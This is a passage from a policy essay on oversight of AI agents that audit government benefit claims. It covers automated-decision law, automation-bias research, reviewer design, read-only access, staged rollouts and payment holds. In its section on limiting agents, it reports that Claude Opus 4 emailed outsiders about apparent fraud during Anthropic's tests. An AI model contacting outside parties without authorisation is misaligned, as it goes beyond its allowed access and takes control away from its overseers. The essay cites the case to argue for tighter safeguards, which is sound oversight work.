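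These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, with a deadline of August 2, 2030 for older systems used by public authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the first date to as late as December 2, 2027, so an agency needs to check which date governs its system. Since February 2025, the Act has banned predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime. An agent that named likely future fraudsters from personal characteristics alone could violate this ban.

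### The United Kingdom

Britain has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since the Social Security Act 1998. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of Article 22 to permit most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. But an organization that makes a significant automated decision has to tell the people affected and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene.

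A decision counts as automated under the 2025 law if it lacks meaningful human involvement. An official who approves an agent's recommendations without examining them probably isn't meaningfully involved. If the official does examine them, the law's safeguards for automated decisions don't apply, but the claimant still has the normal right to appeal.

Britain also has statutory guidance in the Cabinet Office's *Code of Data Matching Practice for the National Fraud Initiative* (2015), which covers the initiative's matching of data from public bodies. The government last updated the code's page in August 2026.

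### Australia

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended reform. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 provisions in Australian legislation that authorize automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

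Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, introduced on September 7, would make a framework mandatory. Private member's bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

For now, Australia's Parliament examines each new provision separately. Senate committees check whether a computer would make discretionary decisions or apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual judgment, according to *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's bills. Deciding whether someone deliberately lied, for example, requires individual judgment.

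From December 10, 2026, organizations will have to disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) consulted on this duty in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). The duty also covers software that does something substantially and directly related to making the decision, so it should cover an agent that only recommends. But the disclosure wouldn't help a particular claimant much, since it doesn't include what the agent concluded about them.

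### Do reviewers catch wrong advice?

All these rules rely on a person noticing when the software is wrong. The evidence on whether people do is mixed, and most of it comes from fields other than fraud.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast scans. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong. These are the percentages of scans that the radiologists categorized correctly:

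| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. All the participants could see the original image, so access to the evidence isn't enough if the reviewer sees a confident answer first.

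A study of real decisions was more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information that the software didn't use, such as the caller's allegations. This may explain why they did better than the radiologists, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

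People may be just as deferential to human advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that participants followed an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily if it fit a stereotype about a group. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suspected had made officials more alert to discrimination.

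Fraud examiners may have biases of their own. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that they can rely too heavily on an AI tool's risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know, and that this is a predictable result of making decisions under pressure. Ugale wants agencies to use pilots and audits to study how examiners work with these tools, as well as whether the model is accurate. This seems right, but the argument would be stronger with an experiment that gave working examiners a mix of real frauds and data artifacts. Involving investigators wasn't enough in Michigan, at least.

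### Making review more than a signature

Reviewers need time. A reviewer expected to clear 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to read the agent's report but not to obtain a payslip. Reviewers also need access to the source records and a way to contact the claimant, because an agent's summary may leave out a document that contradicts it.

Staff reviewing a fraud finding could examine the records and write down a provisional view before opening the agent's conclusion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, such as asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so staff preference is a poor basis for choosing a review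 screen.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject a recommendation. If rejecting it takes three forms and accepting it takes one click, a busy employee will tend to accept. Savings targets also encourage acceptance. GAO's Thomas said reviewers need to understand both fraud and AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says*.

An agency can measure whether these checks are working. Suppose an agent recommends action in 1,000 cases, and later checks show that 200 of the recommendations were wrong. If reviewers rejected only 20, at least 180 wrong recommendations got past them. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret alone, because it can also mean that the agent is very accurate. To tell the difference, the agency can slip recommendations it knows are wrong into the review queue. If reviewers approve 40 out of 50 of these, their approval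 of a real case is very weak evidence that the recommendation is right. The planted cases should use invented claimants, so that an approval can't harm anyone.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Even good reviewers can't help if the agent has already acted. The simplest protection is to let it read records but not change them. In many databases, an administrator can do this with one command:

```
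GRANT SELECT ON claims, payments TO audit_agent;
```

An agent with read-only access to death and payment records can't edit a date of death or put a hold on a payment. It can store its flags in a separate table that the payment software never reads. This prevents a false flag from automatically triggering action against a person, but it doesn't make the flag more accurate.

Database permissions also aren't enough. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 emailed outsiders about apparent fraud, which an agent could do without write access to any record. An auditing agent should have no email account, no open internet access and no way to contact claimants. The agency should log every query for later reviews and to protect people's privacy.

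### Proof, intent and notice

The agency should have to prove that someone owes money. Robodebt reversed this, leaving recipients to disprove debts with old payslips. The Privacy Act takes a better approach by telling federal agencies to collect information, as far as practicable, directly from the person it could count against. If that person doesn't answer, the agency should ask the employer or bank instead of treating the silence as evidence.

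An agency should decide separately whether someone was overpaid and whether they lied. MiDAS combined the two decisions by turning unanswered questionnaires into fraud findings. The agency could first settle the overpayment without a penalty. A different official would then consider intent only if there was evidence of what the person knew, such as a signed form denying a job that had started the week before. This would take longer in the few cases that really are fraud, but it would keep many people who made a mistake from being accused.

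The notice has to reach the person. The US matching rule requires this, but its default 30-day response period starts when the agency mails or otherwise provides the notice. Someone who recently moved could lose the whole period if the letter goes to their old address. Before relying on a missed deadline, the agency should check for returned mail, try phoning the person and look for a newer address in other records.

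A useful notice states which records the agency used, what period they cover, how it calculated the amount and what evidence would change the finding. It should also disclose that an AI agent was involved and give a phone number. The claimant needs a specific claim to answer, such as "Your employer reported $6,000 for April to June, and you reported no earnings in May," rather than "Our records indicate a discrepancy in your earnings."

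Payments should generally continue while someone disputes a finding. The matching rule requires an agency to wait only until the response period ends, even if the dispute is unresolved. The Supreme Court went further in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), requiring a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because a recipient cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on in the meantime. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because eligibility for those benefits doesn't depend on financial need. The reasoning in *Goldberg* seems much more relevant to benefits that pay for food or rent.

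### Small batches and automatic halts

An agency can limit the harm from an unknown flaw by acting on a small group first. If HMRC had begun its child benefit suspensions with 500 claimants, and 61 percent of them had been eligible as in the full rollout, about 305 eligible families would have lost payments instead of about 14,400, and HMRC would have known that something was wrong.

The agency should also set a reversal rate at which it has to stop. Suppose it can tolerate 5 percent of its findings being wrong and decides to stop if 10 or more of the first 100 are wrong. If the true error rate is 5 percent, it has only about a 3 percent chance of stopping unnecessarily. If the true rate is 20 percent, the chance of stopping is more than 99 percent. At a true rate of 10 percent, the chance of stopping within the first 100 is only about 55 percent, so the agency should keep counting errors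 across later batches.

Counting only successful appeals would undercount wrong findings, because many people never respond, as in the Robodebt pilots, and their cases would look correct. The 100 cases should be a random sample that staff investigate fully, including people who didn't reply. The agency also has to wait for the results before sending the next batch. Social Security skipped a planned wait of this kind in 2025 before marking millions of people as dead.

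### Correcting every copy

A cleared person can still suffer if the accusation remains in another database, as happened with the Dutch fraud signaling list. The US Privacy Act partly addresses this. If a federal agency corrects a record, it has to inform anyone to whom it disclosed the record, as long as it kept an account of the disclosure. It doesn't have to keep such an account when its own employees use the record, so copies inside the agency can easily go uncorrected. Agencies can also exempt some investigative files from the right to request a correction.

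Using an AI agent adds places to check when a fraud finding is reversed. The fraud label may survive in the agent's saved notes, in a risk score that used it, or in the past cases that an agency uses to train its next model. The agency should give every finding an identification number and attach it to each copy, so that staff can find them all. After telling recipients about an error, the agency should confirm that they fixed it.

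Wider data sharing makes a wrong fraud label harder to correct, because each additional copy of the data is another place where the label can remain. *States sue to block feds from sharing personal data of millions* (ABC News, 2026) reports that more than 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in August 2026 to stop the Trump administration from getting broad access to data on millions of people who receive aid for low-income families.

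### A named official

A specific official should approve each batch of adverse actions and be responsible for stopping it. Requiring this approval wouldn't prevent arguments about blame like those over MiDAS, but it would establish who had to look at the error rates before the letters went out.

Someone who loses a benefit because of an inaccurate federal record can sue under the US Privacy Act, but can recover damages only by showing that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. An AI agent's mistake, approved by an honest but careless reviewer, would probably not meet that standard. Agencies should therefore repay what they took, with interest, without making people sue.

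### How much evidence each step needs

This table sets a higher standard of evidence for more harmful steps. It is a proposal, although several rows draw on existing law:

| Consequence | Minimum evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for data repair | An unusual value or pattern | The agent |
| Question to the claimant | The anomaly remains after the agent has tested innocent explanations | A caseworker |
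| Short payment hold | Specific signs that this payment is wrong and would be hard to recover | A caseworker, with automatic expiry |
| Reducing or stopping a benefit | Confirmation from a source outside the match, and the claimant's response or repeated attempts to get one | A trained reviewer |
| Debt | The same, plus a calculation for each payment period using actual amounts | A trained reviewer |
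| Fraud penalty | An established overpayment, plus evidence that the person knowingly misled the agency | A separate official |
| Prosecution | Original documents and witnesses that could prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt | Prosecutors, then a court |

The agent decides alone only in the first row, where a mistake wastes some staff time. In the last row, its output should be only a lead. A prosecutor who relied on a database match would have to explain every field in it to a court, so it makes more sense to rely on the application form itself.

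### The cost of waiting

The best argument against these checks is that they give thieves time to get away. The Congressional Research Service noted that recovering money after payment, known as "pay and chase", is difficult and can cost more than the original payment. An identity thief who has emptied a bank account won't respond to a notice, and a 30-day notice period could allow another month of payments.

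The risk of permanent loss is a good reason to check earlier, but a much weaker reason to check less. A typical claimant with a disputed overpayment has an address and future benefits from which the agency can recover money. The risk is concentrated in cases such as new claims under stolen identities and sudden changes of bank account. A short hold on the payment can work well in these cases because it gives staff time to call the person named on the claim.

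Tepping's rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss can help decide when a hold is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the payment is wrong, *L* the amount the agency would expect to lose for good by paying it, and *H* the harm that a delay would do to someone entitled to the money. Paying has an expected cost of *p × L*, and holding has an expected cost of *(1 − p) × H*, so the agency should hold the payment if:

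```
p > H / (H + L)
```

Suppose an agency is about to send a first payment of $2,000 to a newly changed bank account and would lose an expected $1,800 if the claim is false. If a ten-day delay would do $200 of harm to an honest claimant, a hold makes sense once the probability that the claim is false exceeds 10 percent. For a regular payment of $500 that covers someone's rent, the expected loss and the harm of a delay might both be $450, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. The harm is hard to put in dollars, and an agency eager to save money may underestimate it, so the agency should publish the figure it uses.

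US law also limits holds. The matching rule forbids suspending a benefit before verification, so an agency can't avoid the rule by calling the suspension a hold. For a new application, the rule prohibits only a "final denial", so it appears to allow a brief delay in deciding. Program deadlines may also limit that delay.

The federal government is also considering much broader pauses. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14395, "Establishing the Task Force to Eliminate Fraud"* (2026) described a March 2026 order that tells a task force to work out when suspected fraud might require "proactively pausing" funding, and noted that agencies' legal power to do this is unclear. The administration has already paused some Medicaid funding to Minnesota while it investigates questionable claims, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Task Force to Eliminate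 Fraud* (2026). Such a pause stops money to a state without any finding about a particular patient or doctor, so it can affect many people against whom there is no evidence.

A hold on an individual payment should cover only that payment, last no more than about ten days, and come with a same-day call or message explaining how to clear it. If no official has confirmed a problem by the deadline, the software should release the money automatically, so that an agency backlog doesn't turn a short hold into an indefinite one.
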